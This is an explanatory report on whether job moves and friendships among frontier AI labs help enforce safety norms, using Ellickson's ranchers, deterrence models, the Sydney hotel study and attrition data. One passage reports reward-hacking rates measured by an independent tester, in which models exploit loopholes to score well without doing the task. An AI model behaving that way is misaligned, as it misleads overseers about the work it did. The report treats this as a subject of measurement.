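# Staff moves and social ties among frontier AI labs, and whether they help the labs enforce norms

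## What would it take for AI labs to police one another?

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of a company, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Only a handful exist, and their staff know each other well. Researchers often move from one lab to another, former colleagues start new labs together, and many of them are friends. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI hope that such a community can hold its members to safety norms without waiting for a regulator. Norms are rules of conduct that members expect of one another and back with approval or disapproval, whether or not the rules are also law. This informal enforcement would work through talk, loss of reputation, refusal to deal or departure, rather than through courts or regulators. Others worry that the same ties carry commercial secrets between labs and leave researchers with little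 attachment to any one lab's rules.

### The labs and the norms

Five American-owned labs matter most. They are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and trains its own models; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok and has become SpaceXAI (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*). At the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic are about level. The best public model of each scores about 174 on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). The others are close behind in time, if not in score. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another, with a new top model from China's Alibaba in between. Anthropic also sold shares to the public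 in November, the first major AI lab to do so according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and OpenAI is preparing to follow.

New labs keep appearing, often led by people who made their names at older ones. For example, the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first model in July 2026 (Ghaffary 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). Outside the United States, the developers mentioned most often are Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades nine companies, these four and the five American labs, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which it publishes twice a year.

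Four norms are candidates for informal enforcement among these companies. One is that a lab should publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will test, monitor and control its most capable models, and then follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published a framework after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary, and companies have kept voluntary promises unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies did best at marking content as AI-generated and worst at securing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

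Another norm is that labs test for dangerous capabilities before release. The frameworks focus on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models that act autonomously. Thinking Machines provides a small example of this norm. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, the company launched its model Inkling 2 Small in November 2026 with the weights closed, and plans to publish them only after outsiders have tested the model for safety. Testing first matters because a lab cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them.

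Another norm is incident reporting, which means that a lab tells outsiders when one of its models, or someone using it, causes serious harm or comes close to it. A lab breaks this norm by staying silent, so breaches tend to be hard to detect.

The last norm forbids a lab to induce recruits to bring their old employer's secrets with them. Unlike the other norms, it is already backed by trade secret law, which protects commercially valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so a wronged lab can sue as well as complain. That lab also has a strong motive to do so, because it bears the loss itself. When a lab skips a safety test, most of the risk falls on the public, and rival labs have much less reason of their own to object.

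### Ellickson's ranchers

The best-known account of how people keep order without courts is Robert Ellickson's *Order without Law* (1991), based on fieldwork among cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California. Ellickson went there to test the Coase theorem, the idea that neighbours will start from whatever rights the law gives them and bargain to an outcome that is good for both. The ranchers did cooperate, but they had only a vague idea of their legal rights and did not use them as a starting point.

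When a cow strayed in the ranching community Ellickson studied, the landowner first rang its owner, who apologised and came to fetch it. If a rancher was repeatedly careless, the others gossiped about him. That was usually enough to produce an apology, according to *Your Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on Ellickson's book. If it wasn't, the neighbours might drive the animal somewhere awkward to collect, or threaten to injure or kill it, and they occasionally carried out the threat. Ellickson found only two cases in which anyone had brought in lawyers.

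Ellickson put this down to the ranchers and their neighbours being a close-knit group, which he defines as one where "informal power is broadly distributed among group members" and "the information pertinent to ..." (pp. 177–78, cited in Yngvesson's *Yale Law Journal* review, *Beastly Neighbors*). Power here means the ability to reward or punish another member without calling on the state. Members must also have a credible prospect of using that power on one another, which in practice requires that they expect to keep dealing with each other. The drinkers in a singles bar at O'Hare airport, for example, are not a close-knit group. A close-knit group can be any size, though gossip works better in small ones, and a person can belong to several at once, through work, a neighbourhood or a church.

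Ellickson predicts that members of close-knit groups will develop norms that maximise the members' total welfare in their everyday dealings with one another. He grants that cooperation inside a group often comes at the expense of outsiders. A norm of keeping quiet about one another's accidents would fit his prediction, as would strict respect for one another's trade secrets alongside a relaxed attitude to safety tests. Even if AI labs turn out to be close-knit, the public could not infer from that alone which norms they will enforce.

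It is also unclear how close-knit Shasta County was. Yngvesson, an anthropologist, points to the retirees and other newcomers who had bought small plots called "ranchettes". They had few allies and none of the ranchers' old ties to county officials, so power in the county was not very broadly distributed. She complains that Ellickson never settles who belongs to the group, and that his evidence that gossip works is mostly people telling him that they gossip. She also finds many lawsuits, petitions and feuds in his own material.

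Her question about membership is even harder to answer for AI labs. An engineer at OpenAI may have a dozen former colleagues at Anthropic and know nobody at DeepSeek. The two American companies might then form something like a close-knit group that excludes a lab that matters just as much to the outcome. The labs also have unequal power. Google could do a great deal to Thinking Machines, which could probably do little to Google except hire its people.

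### Four links in a chain

Ellickson's conditions are easier to test as a sequence of events. For informal enforcement to reach someone who breaks a norm, four things have to happen:

1. Someone sees the breach.
2. The news reaches others who could act on it.
3. Those people judge it alike, as a breach and as one that matters.
4. They impose a cost that the offender feels.

Any of these four links can fail. If, for illustration, each held 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about 24% of breaches (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) would lead to any penalty. Whether that deterred anyone would still depend on how the penalty compared with the gain.

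A lab's framework might promise a full test of whether each new model can help with biological weapons. When a rival is about to launch, the lab might then ship its model after a shortened test.

Only the lab's evaluation team and a few managers see this, while outsiders mostly see what the lab publishes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that most public data on model safety come from the developers' own testing. The start-up Gray Swan is trying to fill that gap with independent measurements. In its tests for reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Such measurements can expose a badly behaved model once it is on sale, but they cannot show whether its maker ran the test it had promised. There are also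 many releases to watch. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between January and 18 November 2026, which is nearly one a week.

Next, the news has to reach people outside the lab. Shared staff and friendships look most useful at this step. One of the evaluators might complain over dinner to a former colleague who now works elsewhere, or she might change jobs and her new team might ask her why. But confidentiality agreements, loyalty to the people she worked with, and the fact that the story reflects badly on her too all give her reasons to keep quiet.

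Even if the story gets round, it may be hard to establish a breach. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found the commitments so vague that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. A friend at the offending lab can say that the shortened test met the commitment, and may be right. Labs have also retreated from their commitments over time. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An employee of any of the four who denounced a rival for this would be denouncing their own employer as well, so staff at these labs might all agree to overlook it.

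Labs also need a way to punish one another for breaking norms. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes its grades of AI labs to create "reputational pressure". In July 2026 the best grade was Anthropic's C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A bad grade or a bad story hurts a lab only if somebody acts on it, such as by taking their business elsewhere, turning down a job offer or resigning. Researchers whom every lab wants to hire are well placed to punish an employer because they can easily leave, whereas a rancher could hardly get away from a bad neighbour without selling the ranch.

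But the system worked partly because the rancher stayed put. He and his neighbours had to face each other again the next year. A researcher who can quit a lab that breaks its promises can also leave behind people who disapprove of him. Job moves can therefore both strengthen and weaken the fourth link, and it isn't obvious without evidence which effect is larger.

The ties could also weaken the norms. At the same dinner, after describing the shortened test, the evaluator may mention an algorithmic insight, an idea for training or running a model more effectively that is simple enough to explain in conversation. Her friend's lab then catches up a little, the race tightens, and there is more pressure to shorten the next test. People who expect to work for several labs may also come to see each lab's framework as a set of rules that binds them only while they work there. A defender of the ties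 would answer that such people can be loyal to the standards of their profession and take those from job to job, which would be better than loyalty to one company. Much of the disagreement is therefore about two factual questions: how much of the talk between labs is judgement and how much is know-how, and whether people who move keep the rules they learned.

### Punishing a person and punishing a company

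Both offenders and enforcers can be people or companies. Ellickson's ranchers were individuals and families, and his mechanism suits individuals best. If a researcher brings his old employer's code to a new job, his reputation follows him, and former colleagues can decline to recommend him or work with him again. But his new employer, which is best placed to punish him, may be glad to have the code and so have a reason not to.

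When a company breaks a norm, often no single person is responsible. In the case of the shortened test, an executive set the date, a manager cut the schedule, and an evaluator signed the form under protest. Friends who shun the evaluator are punishing the person who objected. The company itself can be hurt by losing staff, recruits, customers or investors, but these groups do not all care about the same things. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who may well object more to a late release than to a thin safety report.

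Researchers and companies also differ as enforcers. A researcher who resigns in protest loses her salary and perhaps unvested shares, while everyone benefits, so many people in her position will leave the protest to someone else. A company can impose a heavier penalty by suing or by refusing to hire from the offender, but because it is also a competitor, others will suspect that it complains for its own gain.

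Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, which limits how AI labs can act together. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on the labs to pace AI development jointly and has said that they would need a narrow government waiver to discuss it safely. Plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, provides for regular meetings among the signatories on safety standards, and the newsletter suggests that this might serve as the waiver. A researcher who decides on her own to turn down a job because of what she has heard about a lab does not need a waiver.

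## When does gossip deter rule-breaking, and what does job-changing do to it?

Gossip deters people from breaking a rule when they expect the talk to harm them more than the breach benefits them. The harm depends on how many people hear of the breach, how soon they hear, and whether they act on it. Job-changing spreads the news to more people, but it also lets offenders start again among colleagues who don't know them.

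### What a cheat stands to lose

The condition below is this report's own simplification, and it omits much of what the published models include.

Suppose six labs tell one another in confidence about flaws they find in each other's models. One lab could win some customers once by using a partner's confidences in its advertising. The betrayed lab would then stop sharing with it, and so would any of the other four that heard what happened.

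More generally, N parties deal with one another, and a party that cheats gains g once. It then loses ℓ in every later period for each partner who withdraws. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the cheat gives to the next period relative to this one. If a period is a year and δ is 0.8, a loss of 1 next year matters as much to the cheat as a loss of 0.8 now. When a partner withdraws for good, the cheat therefore counts the loss as δℓ for the next period, δ²ℓ for the one after, and so on, for a total of ℓ·δ/(1−δ).

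The victim always knows about the breach and always withdraws. Each of the other N−2 partners hears of it with probability q, and withdraws if they hear. On average, then, 1 + q(N−2) partners withdraw, and cheating does not pay as long as

g ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] · ℓ · [1 + q(N−2)]

With six labs, ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.8, a cheating lab loses 4 in total for each lab that withdraws. If only the victim finds out (q = 0), the threat of withdrawal deters cheating for any gain up to 4. If each of the other labs has an even chance of hearing, the limit is 12, and if they all hear, it is 20. So a lab that could gain 10 by cheating would cheat if the victim kept quiet, but not if each of the others had an even chance of hearing.

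Large groups need not do worse than small ones. Group size and the chance of hearing enter the condition only through the product q(N−2), which is how many of the people who matter to the offender get the news, on average. So 102 people who each have a 4% chance of hearing produce the same limit, 20, as six labs that hear everything.

### When the record stops following the offender

Now suppose that in each period there is a probability m that the offender's record stops following them, after which everyone deals with them as before. A researcher might join a lab where nobody knows what he did. A company can't move away from its past, but it can replace the executive responsible and say that things have changed, or the people at other labs who remember the episode may leave the industry. A future loss now counts only if the record survives that long, so δ(1−m) takes the place of δ in the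 condition. With m = 0.25, δ(1−m) is 0.6, and each withdrawal costs the cheat 1.5 instead of 4. The largest gain that the threat deters is then:

| Chance that each other partner hears (q) | Record lasts (m = 0) | Record fades (m = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 7.5 |

Suppose there is no movement or talk between six labs, and then their staff start changing jobs. If this raises q from 0 to 0.5 and m from 0 to 0.25, the limit rises only from 4 to 4.5. On average, three times as many partners punish the cheat, but each does so for much less time, so deterrence hardly improves.

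Rearranging the condition shows that, starting from no gossip, movement strengthens deterrence only if the fading rate m is below q(N−2)(1−δ) / [1 + q(N−2)(1−δ)]. In the example, this threshold is about 0.29 when q rises to 0.5 and about 0.44 when everyone hears the gossip (q = 1).

The result also depends on how far ahead people look. With δ = 0.95, the same movement cuts the limit from 19 to about 7.4. With δ = 0.5, it raises the limit from 1 to 1.8. This is because patient people fear losses in the distant future, which a fading record is most likely to wipe out, while impatient people never cared much about those losses. A lab whose managers think the next two years will decide the whole contest counts as impatient. Movement helps restrain such a lab, but the limit starts very low, and the prize for cheating may be far above 1.8.

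All of these comparisons assume that labs would share no gossip without job-changing, which makes job-changing look better than it should. AI researchers also meet at conferences, and many have friends at rival labs whom they have never worked with. If these ties already put q at 0.5, and job-changing raises it only to 0.75 while raising m from 0 to 0.25, the limit falls from 12 to 6. Ellickson's ranchers had the best combination, because they talked a lot and stayed where they were.

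Job-changing can also reduce ℓ, the loss from each withdrawal. A researcher whom several other teams want loses little when a former colleague refuses to work with him. Halving ℓ halves every number in the table. So the argument that job-changing supports norms depends on a large rise in q, in a community where people would otherwise have kept quiet.

### Enforcement among people who rarely meet

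The condition assumes that the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. In many communities people meet a given partner only once or twice, so a victim has no future dealings to withdraw from. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) models two groups whose members are paired with new partners in each period. It finds that cooperation can survive even if people know only what happened in their own dealings. In the model, someone who is cheated starts cheating his later partners, they do the same to theirs, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it. People behave well to avoid setting this off.

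*Sustaining Cooperation*, by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, associates these strategies, which economists call contagion strategies, with large groups that have limited information about past behaviour. In small groups whose members can observe one another accurately, the threat of exclusion enforces the norm instead. Contagion is a poor way to enforce norms, because most of the people it punishes have done nothing wrong and one misunderstanding can set it off. Among AI labs, it would mean that when one lab cuts its safety tests, the others cut theirs, which is the race the safety norms are supposed to prevent. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four labs have already weakened or dropped their promises to pause, so if fear of a general retreat was supposed to stop the first of them, it failed.

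Kandori's other result is more encouraging. If each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and a fixed rule revises it according to the holder's behaviour, the community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Members need to know only a partner's label, not their whole history, much as a bank looks at a credit score. Among AI labs, the grades in the *AI Safety Index* come closest to such a label. But the rule for revising labels has to distinguish punishment from cheating, or a lab that refuses to deal with an offender will get a bad label too.

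According to *Giving Gossips Their Due*, Kandori's result depends on players sharing their information voluntarily. It also describes an experiment by Bolton and colleagues in which accurate information about sellers made buyers more trusting and sellers more trustworthy, but produced less trust than letting the same people deal with each other repeatedly. The condition above ignores that hearing about someone is a weaker basis for trust than knowing them, because it assumes that a partner who hears of a breach reacts exactly as the victim does.

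### News that arrives late

People often hear about misconduct long after it happens. Raub and Weesie (1990) modeled the effect of this delay in what Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014) call probably the first game-theoretic model of network effects. They compared "atomized" interactions, in which nobody learns how their partners treat anyone else, with a system in which everyone learns at once and one in which the news arrives after a lag. The longer the lag, the more restrictive the conditions for reaching an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

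In the simple condition, if the other partners hear k periods late, their part of the penalty, q(N−2), is multiplied by δ^k. With six labs and q = 0.5, a lag of two periods lowers the limit from 12 to about 9.1. If the record also fades, with m = 0.25, the same lag lowers the limit from 4.5 to about 2.6. That is below the limit of 4 that the victim's withdrawal achieved alone when nobody moved and nobody talked.

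An offender who changes jobs often can move on before people learn what he did. Suppose a researcher copies his employer's code, leaves for a second lab, and moves to a third before the first lab works out what happened. The story eventually reaches the second lab, but he no longer works there. Job-changing helps enforcement only if news of an offense reaches the next lab before the offender does. That is more likely when friends pass on warnings before a hiring decision than when people speak up only after a lawsuit.

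Faster news may not be enough to deter rule-breaking. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues tested Raub and Weesie's model in two experiments, reported in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*. They had 156 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, within groups of six. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Reputation effects did not promote cooperation. The players had no careers at stake, so the result doesn't settle what happens among colleagues who have known each other for ten years. It is still a good reason to doubt any calculation, including the one above, that assumes people automatically punish breaches they hear about.

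### Friends who know one another

Whether news spreads depends on whether an offender's contacts know each other. Sociologists call such ties among contacts network closure, and the standard reference is James Coleman's 1988 work. *Effects of Positions in Knowledge Networks on Trust* (2001) summarises the closure argument as the claim that dense networks force people to be trustworthy.

Suppose a researcher has one close collaborator at each of five labs. If the five don't know one another, he can mistreat one and the other four won't find out, so q is 0. If they all talk, q is close to 1. With the numbers used earlier, the largest gain the threat deters rises from 4 to 20, although he has the same number of collaborators.

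Job moves add to closure, though perhaps more slowly than people assume. Ingram and Zou's *Business Friendships* cites research on Silicon Valley, where scientists and engineers who changed employers stayed in the area and kept their friends at the old firm. But one mover creates only one link between two labs, so everyone at the new lab depends on a single account of the old one, from someone who chose to leave it. Closure needs several movers who know each other and can contradict each other's accounts.

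Even then, dense networks don't necessarily spread accurate judgements. Burt and Knez (1995), in *Kinds of Third-Party Effects on Trust*, argue that gossip amplifies whatever is already in a relationship, good or bad. In their network data from a sample of senior managers, mutual contacts increased trust between managers who had a strong relationship and reduced it between those who had a weak one. One plausible reason is that people, out of tact, tend to pass on stories their listener seems ready to believe.

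If AI researchers behave like these managers, they might make excuses for a rival lab they think well of when it ships a model after a shortened test. A lab they already distrust would get the blame whatever it did, so it would have less to lose by breaking the rule. The penalty would then depend more on a lab's popularity than on its conduct, and would only weakly deter either lab.

*Effects of Positions in Knowledge Networks on Trust* separates trust in someone's abilities from trust in their intentions, and people can also trust a lab in one respect but not the other. A researcher who has worked at a rival can vouch for its evaluation team with some authority. But the safety norms depend on whether the rival's managers will listen to that team when a launch date is close, and she may know much less about that.

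Gossip also changes the network that carries it. Shaw, Tsvetkova and Daneshvar (2010), in *The effect of gossip on social networks*, model what happens when A tells B something about C. The gossip strengthens the tie between A and B and weakens the tie each has with C. It destroys a group of three if it never spreads further, but strengthens a large, dense cluster if it spreads throughout. A few lab leaders who complain about one another in private may therefore damage the relationships they would need for enforcement, while gossip among a few thousand researchers could strengthen their ties. This is only a model, but it suggests that friendships among ordinary staff could matter more than those among chief executives.

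### The Sydney hotel managers

Hotels offer a real case of competitors whose friendships upheld a norm. In *Friendships among competitors in the Sydney hotel industry*, Ingram and Roberts (2000) asked whether a hotel does better when its manager is friends with the managers of rival hotels. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, they surveyed the managers of all 51 hotels in Sydney's "international" class and used 12 months of performance data from 1998. They measured performance by yield, or revenue per available room, which rises when a hotel fills more rooms or charges more for them.

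Ingram and Roberts found that friendships with competitors led to "dramatic improvements" in yield. Yield was higher still when a manager's competitors were also friends with each other, which is another case of closure. They give several reasons why closure should help. Managers in a cohesive group can check what they hear and leave customers fewer gaps to exploit. For example, a tour operator who falsely claims that the hotel across the road has offered a lower price risks being caught if the two managers play golf together. A cohesive group can also control its members more easily through norms.

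The main norm was against cutting prices. Ingram returned to the case in *Structure, Affect and Identity as Bases of Organizational Competition and Cooperation* (Ingram and Yue, 2008), which describes how managers imposed social sanctions on colleagues whose price cuts made trouble for their friends. Australian law banned even informal price-fixing, such as a "nod and wink" understanding reached in the pub or on the golf course. The managers stayed within the law because they had not agreed on anything and only disapproved of people who harmed the group.

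This informal enforcement was impressive, and guests paid for it. Other customs helped guests. Managers whose hotels were full sent guests to their friends' hotels, and according to AcaWiki they also worked together on large conferences. AcaWiki reports that Ingram and Roberts took pains to argue that the managers were collaborating, not colluding. Ingram and Zou later wrote more bluntly that the friendships supported "tacit collusion through norms against price-cutting", which brought the hotels substantial economic benefit.

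The study covers one class of hotel in one city over one year, and a single survey can't easily show which way the causation runs. Managers of successful hotels may have found it easier to make friends. It's also unclear how much of a rise in yield came from firm prices and how much from referrals. But Ingram and Roberts also found that managers were more likely to be friends if their hotels competed with each other, so friendships were more common where managers had more to gain from restraint.

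Friendships between AI labs may not make them safer, because the norms they help enforce need not benefit the public. Kandori's labels can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome, including a price norm among hotels as well as honesty among traders. Ellickson's caveat about outsiders applies here too. Friendly labs could, for example, develop a norm against hiring away each other's teams and enforce it very well without any benefit to the public.

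### Breaches that nobody sees, stories that are false, partners who don't care

The condition assumes that a breach always comes to light because the cheated partner notices it. This suits price-cutting and theft better than safety. A lab that skips a promised test has cheated no other lab, so there is no victim to withdraw. In a group of six, the average number of partners who punish is then q multiplied by 5, which is zero if nobody talks, so talk is more valuable here than in the earlier example. If people start to change jobs, so that q rises from 0 to 0.5 and m from 0 to 0.25, the limit rises from 0 to 3.75. For breaches of this kind, some movement is better than silence however fast the record fades, provided that it doesn't fade at once.

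The weak point is that q now depends on someone inside the lab being willing to speak. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that exclusion works in small groups where members can observe behaviour accurately, and members of a small group can't always do that. If only three in ten such breaches come to light, and news of those spreads with q = 0.5, the limit drops from 3.75 to about 1.1.

False gossip also weakens deterrence, even if every true story spreads, because people compare what they would lose by cheating with what they would lose anyway. Suppose a cheat can expect to lose 12, as in the first example with q = 0.5. If an honest lab has a one-in-five chance of losing the same amount to a false rumour, it can expect to lose 2.4, so the threat deters cheating only when the gain is at most 9.6.

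False rumours about AI labs would not be surprising, since rivals gain when people think badly of a competitor, and someone who has just resigned may want to justify the decision. Closure helps if listeners can check a story against independent sources, as the Sydney managers could, but it does harm if five people repeat a story that came from one of them and a sixth counts this as five confirmations.

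Finally, the partners have to be willing to punish. A lab that stops telling an offender about flaws also stops hearing from the offender about flaws in its own models. If the offender has done it no harm, it has good reason to keep sharing and leave the punishing to others. In *Social Capital and Community Governance*, Bowles and Gintis (2001) include a willingness to punish people who break the community's norms in their definition of social capital. They point out that this seems to conflict with the selfish individual of economic theory, so a community that lives by such norms needs members who will accept some loss to uphold them. If only half of the labs that hear of a breach act on it, the limit halves again.

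Friendship may make this worse. Ingram and Zou quote Antonio's advice in *The Merchant of Venice* to lend to an enemy, from whom one can "with better face exact the penalty" if he fails to repay. A friend at another lab is the person most likely to hear about a shortened test, but also the most likely to sympathise with the colleague who signed it off.

The Sydney managers got round this because punishing a price-cutter was in their own interest. When one of them cut his prices, the others lost guests that week. Labs have some stake in each other's safety, since a serious accident at one could turn the public and governments against all of them. But a lab that breaks off useful dealings with a rival loses the benefits straight away, and the accident might never happen.

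## How often do researchers move between labs?

Job changes could make gossip a better or a worse deterrent, depending partly on how many people move. The best public figures suggest that about 7% to 21% of a leading lab's staff leave in a year, and that many go straight to a competitor. These figures come from companies that compile online career profiles, not from the labs.

### Arrivals and departures

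*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the most recent analysis, by the British company Zeki Data. Zeki used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and it may have missed people with little online presence.

In 2025, Anthropic hired about 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

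These ratios do not measure how well a lab keeps its researchers, because they also depend on how fast it is hiring. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. If one hires 20 and the other hires 220, their ratios are 2 and 22, although their researchers were equally likely to leave.

A retention rate is the share of a group of staff who are still there after a set time. The ratio alone can't give it, but the ratio and the lab's growth together give a rough idea of how many people leave. A lab that hires r people for each leaver grows by r − 1 people per departure, so

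leavers per starting employee = yearly headcount growth / (r − 1)

According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%. For every 100 staff at the start of the year, the formula gives about 7 leavers at Anthropic (1.52/21) and about 21 at OpenAI (0.97/4.7).

Labs growing this fast have many more people who could leave in December than in January. At 152% growth, Anthropic would go from 100 staff to 252 in a year. Measured against the midpoint of 176, it would lose about 4 in 100 staff, and OpenAI would lose about 14 in 100 on the same basis.

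The calculation also mixes periods, because the growth rates appear to be averages since 2022, while the ratios for these two labs are for 2025 alone. If Anthropic only doubled its headcount in 2025, about 5 in 100 left, not 7. The gap between the two labs is probably still real, because OpenAI's rate would match Anthropic's 7 in 100 only if OpenAI grew by just 34% or so in 2025.

The mismatch is far worse for Google DeepMind, whose headcount grew by about 27% a year. At that growth rate, the 2026 ratio of 2 implies that 27 in 100 staff leave each year, while the 2023 ratio of 12 implies 2 or 3, so neither estimate is very reliable.

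### How many stay for two years

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers to find start-ups to back, used LinkedIn profiles to measure retention. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The Meta figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI lab separately.

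If people leave at a steady rate, keeping 80% of them for two years means losing about 11% a year, since 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. The table converts the other rates the same way and lists them beside the estimates from Zeki's data.

| Lab | Hires per leaver (Zeki) | Implied leavers per 100 starting staff | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
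| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 7 | 80% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 21 | 67% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | unreliable | 78% | 12% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | no growth figure | 64% | 20% |

The two sources cover different years and kinds of staff, but in both, people leave OpenAI more often than Anthropic. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, allows a rough check on the DeepMind figure. Zeki found that 13 of the paper's 29 named authors had since left, which is about 11% a year. Famous authors probably get more job offers than most of their colleagues, so the rate for ordinary staff may be lower.

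For comparison, SignalFire (2026) reports attrition of about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff at 12 large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. If these are yearly rates, as they seem to be, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had typical attrition. OpenAI lost people noticeably faster.

The 2026 edition has no new retention figures for the labs, and the old ones cover only early recruits. Anthropic's 80% retention rate refers to people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If Anthropic grew by 152% a year, it would become about 25 times larger in three and a half years, and those recruits could make up at most 4% of its research and engineering staff by August 2026. They joined a small company with a strong sense of mission, and people who came later may behave differently.

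Even so, the departure rates are low enough that job moves could help deter offenders. In the earlier example of six labs, movement strengthened the threat of gossip as long as an offender's yearly chance of escaping his record stayed below about 29%. If every researcher who left a lab escaped his record completely, which is surely too pessimistic, the largest gain that the threat deters would still rise from 4 to about 8.7 at Anthropic's 7% departure rate, and to about 5.2 at OpenAI's 21%. However, the example assumes that nobody would have talked without the job moves, and people with something to hide may leave more often than others.

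### Where the leavers go

Gossip between labs also depends on whether departing staff join a rival or leave the industry. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki. At least three in five therefore joined a main American competitor, and each of those labs now has a good number of people who know from experience how DeepMind works.

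SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire expected some imbalance, since Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving staff to recruit from. If these ratios are right, Anthropic's staff could learn much more about OpenAI from new colleagues than OpenAI's staff could learn about Anthropic.

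These direct exchanges are only part of each lab's hiring. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, ranks the companies the labs recruit from. Anthropic's main sources are Google (often Google DeepMind), Meta, the payments company Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and the data company Databricks. OpenAI is not among them, and Anthropic is not on OpenAI's longer list, so the eight-to-one ratio may describe quite a small number of people. Google DeepMind recruits mostly from other parts of Google.

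OpenAI employs more than 400 former Apple staff, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. A recruit from Apple or Stripe has probably never seen how another frontier lab tests its models, so a lab can hire thousands of people from outside the frontier labs and learn little about how its rivals behave.

### The wider market for AI staff

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study job moves on a much larger scale. They start from about 535 million employment records in 58 countries and map moves between publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2022, with separate maps for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. They treat a job as AI work if its title or description contains any of 213 terms, and they count a move when someone leaves such a job for a different parent company.

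AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the share of hires made by the top tenth of recruiting companies rose from 55.8% to 73.0%. This brought it closer to the level for other jobs, where the top tenth's share stayed at about 83%. Companies that had already hired many AI staff also attracted slightly more than their proportional share of new ones. In the American data, a company with twice as many past AI hires as another drew about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other jobs.

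Even so, the leading group changed a lot. Li and colleagues define the core as the top 10% of companies on a score that rises when a company attracts staff from others that are themselves attractive. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the AI core kept its place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% of the core for other jobs. On average, then, more than a quarter of the leading AI employers dropped out of the top group each year, but this doesn't measure how many of their researchers resigned.

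Of the 2,255 firms on the American map for 2022, the best connected had exchanged AI staff with 711 others. Well-connected firms had less network closure around them, meaning that their partners were less likely to have exchanged staff with one another. On average, a firm with ten times as many partners as another had partners about half as densely connected to one another. A retailer and a car maker might each swap engineers with the same technology giant but never with each other, so neither could check gossip about the giant against the other's experience.

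Li and colleagues' findings are a poor guide to frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was a listed company in those years. Li and colleagues also merge subsidiaries into their parents, so Google DeepMind is counted as part of Alphabet, together with Google's advertising business. Moves from American companies to European ones don't appear. The maps stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their ten most central American companies include JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors.

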